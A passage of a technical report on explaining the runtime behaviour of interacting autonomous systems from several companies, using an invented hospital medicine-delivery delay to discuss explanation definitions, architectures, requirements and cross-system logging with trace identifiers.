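# Explaining the runtime behaviour of interacting autonomous systems: records, causes, explanation views and their limits

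## One outcome, several independently built systems

A system of systems is a set of systems that work together although different organisations own, run and change them independently. Examples are a hospital whose robots, lifts, automatic doors and scheduling software come from different makers, and a street shared by several companies' driverless taxis. Explaining their runtime behaviour means using what the systems recorded while they ran to work out how a particular outcome came about, and telling the people who have to act on it. These people are the operators who supervise the running systems, the developers who build or change one of them, and the maintainers who keep the installation working. Each maker usually logs only its own product, so an outcome that arises from interactions between products may not appear in any log.

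Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, set the two conditions for a system-of-systems from which the field still starts. The first is operational independence, which means that if someone took the whole apart, each part could still do useful work for its own customers. The second is managerial independence, which means that the parts actually do run separately, and that their owners acquire them separately and manage them at least partly for their own ends. Size and complexity do not matter. An air defence network without a single authority over it meets Maier's test, while even an intricate missile fails because its motor cannot do useful work on its own.

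The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019) adds that the whole must provide a capability that none of the parts has alone. The standard calls each part a "constituent system"; this report uses the shorter word "component". *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) requires five characteristics, including a geographical distribution under which components exchange only information. A hospital would not meet this requirement, because its robots share floors and can block each other. Maier's two conditions fit the hospital better, and the physical contact between robots turns out to matter.

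### A late delivery

In an invented hospital, five companies each own one component: a scheduler, a delivery robot, a door controller, a lift controller and a contractor's cleaning robot. One morning a medicine arrives fourteen minutes late. The times below are true times, as a perfect clock would show them, and the components' own clocks may differ.

| True time | Component | What it did or received |
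|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Scheduler | Assigns the delivery robot a medicine delivery, due at 10:15 |
| 10:01:00 | Door controller | Closes a corridor |
| 10:01:30 | Delivery robot | Plans a route by lift 2 |
| 10:03:00 | Lift controller | Puts lift 2 in saving mode, following a learned demand forecast |
| 10:03:30 | Cleaning robot | Blocks the door of lift 2, and stays until 10:20 |
| 10:04:00 | Delivery robot | Requests lift 2 |
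| 10:04:01 | Lift controller | Receives the request |
| 10:05:00 | Scheduler | Checks the delivery, finds "waiting", sends no porter |
| 10:09:00 | Delivery robot | Gives up on lift 2 |
| 10:29:00 | Delivery robot | Arrives by a far lift |

Because the example is invented, we also know exactly what would have happened otherwise, which we never do in a real hospital. With the corridor open, the robot would have arrived at 10:08. With the corridor closed but lift 2 in service and unblocked, it would have arrived at 10:11. With only one of the two lift problems removed, it would still have arrived at 10:29, because it needed both a clear door and a lift that was not in saving mode. A porter sent at 10:05:00 would have arrived at 10:13, two minutes before the deadline.

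Nothing in the table is an obvious malfunction. The scheduler did check, and "waiting" was true, but the word applies equally to a robot whose lift is ten seconds away and one whose lift is not coming. The cleaning robot is the easiest to blame, but whether waiting sixteen and a half minutes in front of a lift door counts as a fault depends on what the contractor agreed to do about lifts, which may be nothing.

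### Who can demand a log

The ISO standard sorts systems of systems into four kinds by how much authority anyone holds over the whole. Maier described three of them, and the acknowledged kind came later. This authority also largely determines who can insist on seeing the records, although the scheme was not designed for investigations.

In a directed system of systems, a central manager runs the whole for set purposes. The components can work alone but normally serve those purposes. The manager can require every component to keep a log and can prescribe its contents, even where logging burdens the component's owner. This is possible because, as Maier points out, a designer with this much control can require a component to act against its own advantage.

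An acknowledged system of systems also has recognised objectives, a manager and a budget, but the component owners keep their own funding, goals and development plans, and changes to a component require agreement. The manager can ask for a log, but can insist on one only if the owner agreed to that beforehand. An agreement reached after an incident may be too late, because the component may not have recorded the necessary data.

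The collaborative kind has agreed purposes but no central body with what Maier calls "coercive power". Its members can still refuse to deal with one another. On the internet, which is Maier's example, the standards body cannot enforce its standards, but the large service providers can decline to carry traffic that breaks them. Members could likewise make sharing logs a condition of taking part, though some may be unwilling to share. Svenson and Axelsson, in *Situation Awareness and Decision Making for Constituent Systems*, expect most realistic cases to include components that do not share everything, such as those of competing companies.

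A virtual system of systems has no manager or agreed purpose, so nobody has a role in it that entitles them to a log, though a court or regulator might obtain one from outside. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed three companies' robotaxis, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, blocking one another on a street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes this as the first three-way case on film. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, places it on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, and relays the account of the person filming, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward and the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but the jam continued. The video shows how the cars moved, but each company holds the record of what its own car detected and what it predicted the other two would do.

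According to SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, most real arrangements combine several kinds and shift between them over time, and many go unrecognised until something important happens. The hospital's arrangement may well have been one of the unrecognised ones, since probably nobody had counted the cleaning robot as part of medicine delivery before 10:03:30.

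Maier also warns against the opposite mistake, treating a collaborative arrangement as a directed one. People who do this have less control than they believe, and rely on cooperation across organisational boundaries that does not reliably come. A hospital that pays all five companies could easily make this mistake. Paying for a lift service does not by itself give the hospital access to the lift controller's records, and Honour (2013), in *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems*, notes that there is typically no contract for the system of systems as a whole that could grant a right to such access.

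### How correct components produce a bad outcome

Engineers call behaviour emergent when the whole system shows it but no component shows it alone. Such behaviour is often intended. Cavalcante and colleagues describe drones belonging to several city councils that form a flock to watch a flood zone, with each drone reacting only to its neighbours.

Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues illustrate unwanted emergence with a seat-reservation program in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. One type of process locks the payment data first and then the seat data. Another type takes the same two locks in the opposite order. Processes of the same type can run side by side indefinitely. When the two types run together, one process may hold the payment lock while another holds the seat lock, each waiting for the other to release its lock. The program then halts permanently, even though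 no hardware has failed and each process works correctly when run alone. Whether this happens depends on timing.

Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides by a computer scientist at SRI International, identifies two ways in which engineers can verify every component, and the design as well, and still get a failure. One is a requirement nobody thought of. Such requirements are easy to miss because they often belong to the whole and have no meaning inside any part: "the medicine arrives by 10:15" is not something a lift controller can violate, since it has no notion of medicine. The other is an interaction nobody thought of, which can be written compactly:

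A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q, yet A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P

Engineers could give a sound proof that a delivery robot can board any in-service lift it requests, considering only the robot and the lift controller. They could give another sound proof that the delivery robot and a cleaning robot do not collide. Neither proof covers a cleaning robot that parks in front of the lift door, so when all three systems run together, the delivery robot may be unable to board the lift even though the two robots do not collide.

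The cleaning robot affected the lift and the delivery robot by where it stood, without sending either a message. Kopetz and colleagues distinguish influence through messages from influence through shared physical surroundings. They call an indirect path a "hidden channel" when the sender is unaware of it and the designers left it out of their models. An investigator who collects every message exchanged that morning will find the request at 10:04:00 but no record of the blocked door.

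Testing does not reliably catch emergent behaviour beforehand. Each owner tests its own component against its own requirements and, as Honour observes, none of them is responsible for proving the whole system. Watching the system in operation is often the only way to discover such behaviour, so records from ordinary operation are more valuable than they would be for a single product with a proper test programme.

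Researchers disagree about whether "emergent" means anything more than "not yet explained". Rushby suspects that it mostly does not. A traffic jam, for example, looks emergent until someone adds the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake, and then it follows from the parts. Kopetz and colleagues call a phenomenon emergent if it is of a new kind compared with what the parts do in isolation, whether or not anyone can explain it, so a fully explained deadlock still counts. The late delivery may not qualify under this definition, since a robot on its own can be late.

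An investigator can leave the label open and still use supervenience, a principle that Kopetz and colleagues take from philosophy. It holds that the behaviour of the whole cannot differ without some difference in the parts or in how they interact. If an arrival is late one morning and on time another, it therefore makes sense to look for a difference at the level of components. But many combinations of component behaviour can produce the same late arrival, and the lateness alone does not show which one did. Kopetz and colleagues also concede that behaviour explainable in principle may stay unexplained in practice, when investigators do not know the full extent of the system, the exact timing or the hidden channels.

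### Three different questions

An answer is built from events. An event is something a component did, received or observed at a point in its run. Each row of the hospital table describes one event, except the fifth, which also gives the end of the blockage. A trace consists of the recorded events of a run and any recorded links between them, such as the fact that the request received at 10:04:01 is the one sent at 10:04:00. The table is not a trace, because it lists what happened, while a trace contains only what some component recorded. For example, the cleaning robot may have logged its position but nothing about a lift.

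A trace from one company also tends to cover only that company's systems. On 27 December 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 881*, a Waymo robotaxi and a Serve Robotics delivery robot collided at an intersection in West Hollywood. A press report in the database gives the account of Waymo's spokesperson, who said that the delivery robot paused at the kerb and then drove into the turning lane, and that the car braked hard and touched it at 4 miles per hour. Explaining why the robot paused and then set off would require Serve's records. There are proposals for pooling what different companies' systems observe, including the architecture in *Explainability With Observation Sharing in Long Collaboration Chains of Automated Systems-of-Systems* (Daubaris, Linkola and colleagues, 2024).

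The components can also be software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, an AI that produces text, chooses actions, uses tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and exchanges messages with people or other agents. A team of these agents also leaves a trace, made up largely of messages and tool calls. A team run entirely by one company fails Maier's test of managerial independence, but finding out which agent's step spoiled the result is much the same problem.

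People who ask for an explanation may want to know what happened, what caused it, or why a component decided as it did, and an answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. When the power failed in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025, pictures showed Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some of them blocking others. The pictures established part of what had happened, but not the cause. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested three possibilities: the cars had lost contact with the company's remote assistants, the cars had not accepted anything the assistants could recommend, or requests for help had piled up faster than the system could handle them.

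Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) supports the third. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for a confirmation. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to the congestion. The rule was cautious for each car and had worked in smaller outages. This was one company's fleet, so it was not a system of systems, but the pattern is the same. The account does not explain why a given car asked for confirmation at one dark signal and drove through another. Explaining that component's decision would take more than a complete list of stops and requests.

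The table shows what happened in the hospital. Finding the cause of the delay requires comparisons with runs that did not occur, such as the one with the corridor open. Explaining why the lift controller put lift 2 in saving mode at 10:03:00 requires examining a learned forecast, which may not contain a reason that a person can read.

The same trace also has to serve people with different needs. An explanation view presents selected parts of a trace and its causal analysis for one role and one kind of question. An operator at 10:05 could use the single line "Lift 2 is unavailable, send a porter." The lift company's developer would want the inputs to the forecast at 10:03:00, and the hospital's maintainer would want to know how often robots stop outside lift 2.

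## Deciding who needs an explanation and which part of the system gives it

At 10:05 the scheduler's check found "waiting", and nobody sent a porter. To show the operator something more useful, the hospital would have had to decide beforehand what the operator must be able to find out (a requirements question) and which component supplies the answer (an architecture question).

### What counts as an explanation

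*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines explanations relative to a subject and an audience. Under this definition, a representation of some information explains something to a group of people if any typical member of the group comes to understand that thing by processing the representation. In the paper's example, a navigation system takes a driver off the freeway and straight back on. The system's log of traffic messages records an accident on the skipped stretch. The log may explain the detour to an engineer, but the average driver needs something simpler, such as an accident symbol on the map.

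A related definition by Köhl and colleagues adds the context in which people receive the explanation and the aspect they want to understand. In the hospital, the subject is the late delivery, the audience is the operators, the context is 10:05 with ten minutes left, and the aspect is whether lift 2 is coming. When the lift company's developer looks into the same delivery a week later, the subject is the same but the audience, context and aspect are different.

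Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare this definition with three others and refine it. In their version, an explanation serves a stated goal and need only contribute to understanding, because people often come to understand something over several exchanges. They also separate the system that explains from the system whose behaviour it explains, and call a system self-explainable only if it explains its own behaviour. The separation suits a hospital, where the scheduler's screen might have to explain what a lift did.

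Leue and colleagues also propose that an explanation must consist of provably correct information. This is too strict for a system of systems, because a proof holds only for the model it is based on, and they concede that models of a system's surroundings contain idealisations. An explanation could be provably correct for a model of the lift controller and still omit the cleaning robot at the door.

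A test from Bohlender and Köhl is easier to apply. A representation carries information about something if it would have been different had that thing been different. The scheduler's "waiting" fails this test because it did not depend on whether the lift was coming. Unlike a faithful explanation, a made-up story does not carry the information people need in order to understand, however convincing it sounds.

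Opening the logs to everyone would not be enough either. An operator with access to five companies' logs at 10:05 would probably still have had no explanation. Such access gives what Woodgate, Collins and colleagues call "transparency", which is observers' freedom to see information about a system. They distinguish it from explainability in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*.

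### What people ask

*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff) lists the forms of question that a system with several components should accept. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) adds "why can't you?", a question about something the system has not done yet.

| Form | Example from the hospital | What an answer needs |
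|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did the robot take the far lift? | The events that led to the choice |
| Why this and not that? | Why did the medicine arrive at 10:29 and not at 10:11? | A difference between the actual run and the one the questioner has in mind |
| Why not? | Why did the scheduler send no porter? | The options open to the scheduler, including those it did not take |
| Why believe this? | Why did the lift controller's forecast come out as it did at 10:03? | The inputs to the forecast |
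| What if? | Would the medicine have been on time with the corridor open? | A model of the system, or another run |
| Why can't it? | Why can't the robot use lift 2 now? | The present state of the lift and its door |
| How does it work? | What does saving mode do? | Documentation, and usually no trace |

A contrastive question has the form "why this and not that?", and its answer depends on the second half. The two lift problems explain why the medicine arrived at 10:29 and not at 10:11. The corridor closure does not, because the robot could have arrived at 10:11 with the corridor closed. If someone asks instead why the robot went to lift 2 and not along the corridor, the closure is the whole answer. People often leave the second half unsaid, so an interface may have to prompt the user for it.

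As Winikoff points out, someone who asks a what-if question supplies the difference and wants to know the outcome, whereas someone who asks a contrastive question supplies the outcome and wants to know the difference.

"Why not?" questions are the hardest to answer from the records. A log can show which component chose an action, but it normally has no entry for an action that no component chose. If someone asks why the scheduler didn't send a porter, either the recorder must have stored the alternatives the scheduler considered, or somebody has to examine the scheduler's program to find out what would have made it send one.

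Luckcuck and colleagues propose answering "why can't you?" questions with a dry run. In their example, an inspector asks an inspection rover in a nuclear waste store why it cannot go to a certain point. The explainer passes the instruction to go there to the rover's decision program to see what prevents it. The answer is that the point is too close to a waste drum. This is feasible within one company's product, but the hospital could not do the same with the lift controller unless the lift company provided for it.

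### How soon the explanation has to arrive

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) distinguishes three types of explanation by their timing. A real-time explanation comes during the behaviour. A post-action explanation comes after a short delay, while people can still use it. A forensic explanation follows a longer investigation, for example of a complex failure.

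The porter example shows how short the first window can be. A porter sent at 10:05 would have needed eight minutes. If the walk always takes that long, the explanation had to arrive by 10:07 for the deadline to be met. The robot gave up on lift 2 at 10:09, so a design that alerts the operator when a robot gives up would have produced a correct explanation two minutes too late.

A post-action explanation, shortly after 10:29, could help the operator decide whether to keep the next delivery away from lift 2. A forensic explanation could use records from all five companies, which nobody could have put together at 10:05. Leue and colleagues also allow for explanations before the event. For example, the lift controller could have announced at 10:03:00 that lift 2 was going into saving mode, a minute before the robot requested the lift.

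Someone also has to decide what triggers an explanation. A constant stream of explanations covers every case, but people may miss the important ones. Explaining only on request avoids this and suits a developer who already knows that something went wrong. It would not have helped the operator, who had no reason to ask because "waiting" looked normal. So real-time explanations for operators usually need an automatic trigger.

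### Three requirements for the hospital

People often write explanation requirements too vaguely to build or test. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement for a mathematics app that called for explanations to make the interface easier to understand, but didn't state which parts were hard, when the explanations should appear or how to check the result. Developers gave it the lowest rating for ease of implementation.

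Their guideline lists ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several overlap. The most useful for engineers are probably singularity (each requirement covers one thing), verifiability (it contains something to measure) and completeness (it names the actor, trigger, behaviour and expected outcome).

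The following requirements apply these properties to the hospital. The time limits are choices made for the example.

| Role | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When a robot with a timed delivery has waited 60 seconds for a lift, the scheduler shows the operator, within 10 seconds, whether the robot can board that lift. | Staff send a robot to a lift in saving mode and time the message. They repeat the test with a blocked door. |
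| Developer at the lift company | When a developer selects a mode change from the past 30 days, the lift controller lists, within one minute, every input to the demand forecast behind that change. | The developer runs the same version of the forecast on the listed inputs and checks that the result matches. |
| Maintainer | On the first day of each month, a reporting tool lists every period in the previous month when a robot stood at a lift door for more than two minutes. | Staff park a robot of each make at a lift door for three minutes and check the next list. |

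On the morning of the late delivery, the operator's message would have appeared by 10:05:10, leaving time for the porter. But the scheduler can show the message only if it receives the lift's mode and a signal about the door. The maintainer's list depends on either the cleaning contractor's position data or a sensor at each lift. The hospital would have to add the reporting tool itself. Testing these requirements before an incident would show which data the hospital lacks.

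There is little evidence for the guideline. Obaidi and colleagues drew it from the literature, interviews with three developers and a survey that 20 people completed. They then compared writing requirements by hand with writing them in a tool that checks drafts. Six practitioners wrote 23.5% faster with the tool, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. Both groups of requirements followed the guideline, so the comparison does not show that the guideline itself improves anything.

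It also cannot show whether a hospital has picked the right requirement. Practitioners ranked correctness highly, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge it from the wording alone. Asking users whether they need an explanation is not always reliable, because they tend to say yes when offered one without thinking of the drawbacks at that moment. One drawback is delay, and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can slow operators' decisions when time is short.

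### One explainer for the whole system

Once the requirements are written down, the hospital can ask which component should meet them. Luckcuck and colleagues give the most centralised answer. They route all of a robot's information through a "Central Executive", which contains both the program that makes the main decisions and the explainer. Other components may communicate directly as long as the Central Executive gets a copy of what they send. The explainer therefore has all the information that the decision program had.

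Such a design requires a single owner. None of the hospital's five companies is likely to let another company's program make its decisions, so the Central Executive would work within the delivery robot but not across all five components.

The Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain loop, or MAB-EX, leaves the decisions where they are and adds a layer on top. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted it from an IBM design for systems that adjust themselves. The layer works in four steps:

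1. Monitor: it collects sensor data, commands and earlier explanations. In the hospital these would include the lift request at 10:04:00 and the mode of lift 2.
2. Analyze: it checks whether anything needs explaining, either because a person has asked or because the behaviour departs from earlier behaviour, as an unusually long wait would.
3. Build: it finds possible causes in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions.
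4. Explain: it uses a model of the recipient to turn the result into a text, an image or a message that another machine can process.

Blumreiter and colleagues illustrate the loop with a driver who has to stop at roadworks although the lane ahead looks clear. The layer gives two reasons: another car is coming through the narrow section, and a priority vehicle has registered to pass. If the driver asks why that vehicle has priority, the layer searches back for the event that gave it priority and finds the registration of an emergency vehicle.

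The explanations depend on the explanation model, which in its simplest form is a tree with the visible behaviour at the top, possible reasons below it and a condition to check for each reason. People who know how the system works internally have to write the tree, and it covers only the reasons they thought of. Suppose the tree for "robot waits for lift" contains "lift busy" and "lift in saving mode" but no blocked door. At 10:05 the layer would correctly report saving mode. If an operator then had lift 2 put back into service, it would not have helped, because the cleaning robot stayed at the door until 10:20.

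Blumreiter and colleagues allow experts or a learning algorithm to add a behaviour that the model lacks. This helps when the behaviour recurs, but the first explanation will be missing or late. They also sketch a richer model, made of executable scenarios, that the system can simulate forward to answer questions such as when the driver may pass.

Writing these models takes a lot of work. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) propose extracting them from the models engineers already use in design. They start from timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and connect each action to the conditions that allow it. Engineers then hide what a given audience does not need, and experts add what the design model left out, such as the traffic rule behind a numerical limit. Schwammberger and Klös describe the process without implementing it. In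 the hospital, five makers would have to hand over their design models or extract the explanation models themselves.

MAB-EX therefore assumes deep access and a single vocabulary. It suits one company's fleet, or a directed system of systems, when engineers can list in advance the situations that will need explaining. Blumreiter and colleagues name cooperation between systems as an open challenge, because the systems would first have to align their terms. They also foresee people adding explainers later to systems that cannot explain themselves. These explainers would work by observing the system from outside. A sensor at the door of lift 2 could serve as such an explainer for the cleaning robot.

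### An explainer for each component

Winikoff gives every component its own explainer and its own "black box", which records the details that explainer needs. A route planner and an image classifier, for example, work on different principles, so they need different explanation techniques and different records. Users ask questions through a single interface that hides the separate explainers and recorders. The interface keeps a model of what each user already knows and filters the answers accordingly.

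In Winikoff's opening scenario, an investigator asks a self-driving car why it did not stop for a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks about the second reason, and further questions lead to the image-processing component, which had not recognised the pedestrian as a human because packages hid part of the body. This works only if users can ask about each part of an answer separately, and if each part refers to the component that can provide more detail.

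The interface also has to find the right explainer. It can send the question to all of them, and those with nothing to contribute reply to say so. If every component has its own distinct set of actions, a fixed index from actions to components is enough. Otherwise, each action can carry a tag naming the component behind it. The explainer can then answer from the black box alone, which keeps it separate from the running system but may require a lot of storage, or it can also query the component, for example by presenting the same image again with small changes.

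The difficulty starts when several components share a decision. In the car, the sensing component might rule out braking and pass the problem to a set of rules, which might pass it to a planner. Winikoff leaves open what the interface should do if it gets no meaningful answer or more than one, and what happens if no single component is responsible because the outcome came from several agents following a protocol.

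The late delivery is such a case. If the operator asks why the medicine is late, the explainers of the lift controller, the door controller and the cleaning robot reply "don't ask me", because these components have no data about medicine. The delivery robot's explainer answers that lift 2 did not come and refers to the lift controller. The lift controller's explainer gives saving mode as the reason and refers to no other component. The cleaning robot sent no message to the delivery robot or the lift controller, so no reference leads to it.

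A cautious interface would show all the partial answers rather than present the last one in the chain as the cause. It would also list the components that gave no answer and pass the case to someone who can compare the events across components.

This architecture requires less of the companies than a central one does. Each can write its own explainer, keep its records private and share only answers. The companies must agree on the forms of questions, answers and references, but the concepts inside an answer can differ between components. The architecture is therefore a reasonable choice for acknowledged and collaborative systems of systems, where owners may be willing to answer questions but not to hand over logs. It has a drawback for maintainers, who need to know which of the five companies to call, because Winikoff wants users to see a single system.

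Houzé's design for smart homes, described in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024), also has local explainers, but it has a central reasoner called Spotlight as well. Each local explainer monitors one component and describes its behaviour in predicates and events that do not depend on the component's type. Spotlight coordinates the local explainers and produces an explanation for the whole system.

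The shared terms let a central reasoner combine facts that no message connects. If the cleaning robot's explainer reports "stationary at position P" and the lift's explainer reports "door at position P", the central reasoner could infer that the robot was in the way. This requires the contractor to supply a local explainer and both companies to use the same map.

Agreeing on those terms is hard. In *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (2022), Houze, Diaconescu and colleagues say that the variety of devices is an obstacle to a system-wide vocabulary, and that components come, go and change while the home is running. Their earlier paper, *A Decentralized Approach to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence for Autonomic Systems* (2020), also treated the home as a decentralised system of this kind. The design is worth the effort where components are often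 added or removed and someone, such as a platform owner, can set the vocabulary. A home is more likely to have such a person than a hospital with five contracts.

### Checking components against one another

The architectures described so far produce an explanation for a person after a question or a trigger. In *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023), subsystems also exchange explanations. Each subsystem gives reasons for its behaviour, which the others can use to make better decisions. People receive a separate explanation, mostly a causal chain, based on the same material.

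*System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations* describes an architecture in which a "reasonableness" monitor around each subsystem checks its decisions against commonsense data and rules. The subsystems belong to overlapping committees. When errors or inconsistencies affect the whole system, an explanation synthesizer builds an argument tree that people can use to trace what supports a decision and to construct counterfactuals. The architecture has found wrong labels in data from semi-autonomous vehicles and reconciled inconsistencies in simulated driving scenarios.

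In the hospital, a monitor could check the rule that a robot should not wait for a lift that is out of service. The robot's request and the lift's saving mode would have broken that rule at 10:04:01, a minute before the scheduler's check. The blocked door would have gone unnoticed unless some component reported it, because the synthesizer can only reconcile what the subsystems report.

Gilpin assumes that subsystems work towards a common goal and communicate in a common symbolic language. These assumptions are reasonable for the parts of one car, but doubtful when the components belong to five companies and each serves its owner's ends. The approach is most attractive inside one product, or in a closely managed installation where several components observe the same situation and may contradict each other.

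### Sharing observations between companies

Daubaris and colleagues start with the companies that provide the systems. Their blueprint, which they present as a vision, is meant to make processes and events easier to understand along long chains of collaboration involving several such companies. They illustrate it with an automated supply chain and give examples of how different stakeholders would benefit.

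A company that shares its observations discloses some raw data and lets others draw conclusions from it, while one that shares only explanations keeps control of the conclusions. Observations are more useful when nobody knows in advance which question will matter, but the companies have to agree on what to release and how to recognise the same parcel in each other's data.

This approach makes most sense where work passes from one company to the next and each wants to see what happened before and after its own part. The hospital only partly fits this description. The scheduler, the delivery robot and the lift form a chain for each medicine, but the cleaning robot is not part of that chain, and an agreement among its members would probably have left the cleaning robot out.

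### How much of this exists

Beyer and colleagues reviewed the field and found few working systems. They searched four digital libraries and selected 105 studies from 507 results up to April 2025. They call a system self-explainable if it can generate and output explanations of its behaviour at runtime. Only 24 of the 105 studies met this definition, which they say they applied with some flexibility. They describe most of the work as theoretical or conceptual. Their table of the 24 lists eleven as concepts or theories, eight as architectures and four as technologies or use cases, and leaves one unlabelled.

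Beyer and colleagues require an explanation of behaviour to include the important features, at least one reason and the steps that followed. Their definition therefore excludes methods that only rank a model's inputs by their influence on the output. A list of the inputs that most influenced the lift controller's forecast would not qualify, although it might be exactly what the lift company's developer wants.

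The definition also does not require an explanation to be faithful. One of the 24 studies prompts a language model to judge whether a web address is a phishing attempt and to justify the verdict within forty words. The model produces an explanation at runtime, but that explanation may not reflect what led it to the verdict.

Beyer and colleagues also propose six levels of self-explainability. At Level 0 there is no explanation. At Level 1 people can access one at runtime, and at Level 2 the system recognises on its own that its behaviour needs explaining. At Level 3 it also tailors explanations to different audiences, at Level 4 it adapts and elaborates them in response to the user, and at Level 5 it can explain all its behaviour, including hypothetical cases. The smart-home architecture of Houzé and colleagues reaches Level 2, and no system built so far goes beyond it. The ratings of purely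 conceptual work are less dependable, because the text of the review describes MAB-EX as the only approach to reach Level 4 on paper, while the table lists it at Level 3 and a different proposal at Level 4.

Only one of the 24, a theoretical paper by Fey and colleagues, is explicitly about systems of systems. It treats an explanation as an update to the recipient's knowledge, and the recipient can be another system. In the hospital, the lift controller could have sent the scheduler such an update at 10:04:01, and the scheduler could have called a porter without waiting for the operator.

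A single self-explaining system that met all three of the hospital's requirements would be at Level 3, and nobody has built one yet. Meeting the requirements separately is easier. The developer's list is available on request, as at Level 1. The operator's message needs the lift's mode, a signal from the door and one fixed rule in the scheduler. The hospital could start with these two and ask each company for an explainer when its contract comes up for renewal. It could add a central reasoner once the companies share a map and a vocabulary.

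## Recording events so that logs from different systems can be joined

The lift company's developer can list the inputs to a forecast only if the lift controller stored them when it ran the forecast. Someone investigating the late delivery needs similar records from five companies' products, and then has to match one company's entries to another's. Both tasks are much easier if the components record the right fields.

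### What a record needs

In the table's example, the change to saving mode happened at 10:03:00, but the lift controller stamped it 10:04:30 because its clock was 90 seconds fast.

| Field | Example | What nobody can work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Component and version | Lift controller, with its software release | Whether the program a developer is now reading is the one that ran |
| Inputs received | The demand data behind the forecast | Whether the component chose badly or had bad information |
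| Output | Lift 2 goes into saving mode | What the other components had to deal with |
| Configuration | The demand level below which saving mode starts | Whether to change the program or a setting |
| Triggering event | The identifier of the forecast run | Whether a request, a timer or a person set the event off |
| Local time | 10:04:30 | How long the component worked or waited |
| Local sequence number | 811 | The order of events inside the component, and whether any record is missing |

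Sequence numbers look redundant beside timestamps, but a jump from 811 to 813 reveals a missing record, which a timestamp cannot do.

The record has to include the component's version because looking it up later may give the wrong answer. Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, points out that owners change their components as they need to, with hardly any coordination across the whole system. A week after the delivery, the lift controller may be running a different release. Developers also need the version to find the right source code. In a paper in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Vierhauser and colleagues propose linking runtime records to source code, configuration files and requirements documents. They observe that monitoring tools for systems of systems mostly detect violations and give little help in diagnosing them.

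Inputs are the most important thing to record, because the same output can have different causes. Suppose the log shows only that the scheduler checked the delivery at 10:05:00 and did nothing. If the scheduler had a report that lift 2 was out of service and did not act on it, its developer has a bug to fix. If it had only the word "waiting", it worked as designed and the status message needs more detail. Recorded inputs have also measurably helped programs find the responsible agent in teams of language-model agents. Rerunning a component also requires its recorded inputs and random state.

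Answering "why not?" questions also requires a record of rejected alternatives. In the porter's case, the scheduler would have to store the options it compared at 10:05:00 and why it ruled out the porter. A route planner may compare thousands of routes, but storing the best two or three with their estimated arrival times would answer most questions about why the robot took one route instead of another. Some components, such as a neural network that outputs a steering angle, don't compare named options, so the best substitute is to store their inputs and exact version. A developer can then at least find out later which changes to the inputs would have changed the output.

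### An identifier that travels with the request

The event that triggered a record is often in another company's log. If a lift controller writes only "request received", and several robots request lifts every minute, an investigator has to guess which request the record refers to. Distributed tracing avoids the guess by sending an identifier with each request.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a message header for this purpose called `traceparent`. It consists of a version number, a trace identifier of 32 characters, a parent identifier of 16 characters and a pair of characters for flags. The trace identifier stays the same for the whole job, while the parent identifier changes at every step. In the hospital it would work like this:

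1. The scheduler creates a trace identifier for the delivery and sends it to the robot with the assignment, along with a parent identifier that stands for the assignment.
2. The robot stores both. When it requests lift 2, it sends the same trace identifier with a new parent identifier that stands for its own request.
3. The lift controller stores both with its record of the receipt.

Anyone who can search the three logs for the trace identifier can then rebuild the chain from the assignment to the lift. A second header, `tracestate`, can carry each company's own tracing data, so companies can keep their existing tools.

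The W3C standard requires any tracing tool that receives the header to send it on with its own requests. Even a product that collects no traces can forward the header unchanged. Forwarding it is therefore one of the easier things to ask of a company that won't share its logs, since the identifiers are random numbers and reveal little.

The chain can still break between components that exchange messages. W3C defined the header for HTTP, the protocol of the web, but other protocols need their own extensions, and a lift controller may well use a protocol without such an extension.

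Sampling causes another kind of break. Many tools record only some requests, because recording every one can use too many resources under heavy load. If the scheduler, the robot and the lift controller each picked one request in a hundred independently, all three would record the same delivery about one time in a million. One of the flags therefore shows whether the caller may have recorded the request, but the next component can ignore it. For rare failures it is better to decide afterwards, keeping the records of every late delivery and discarding most of the others. W3C also lists this option, which requires every component to hold its records until it receives the outcome of the delivery.

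Companies may also restart the trace at their boundary, for privacy or because an attacker could send forged identifiers that collide with real ones. W3C asks for as few restarts as possible. A company that restarts a trace could log the old identifier next to the new one, and that single record would be enough to rejoin the two halves.

### Influences that no request carries

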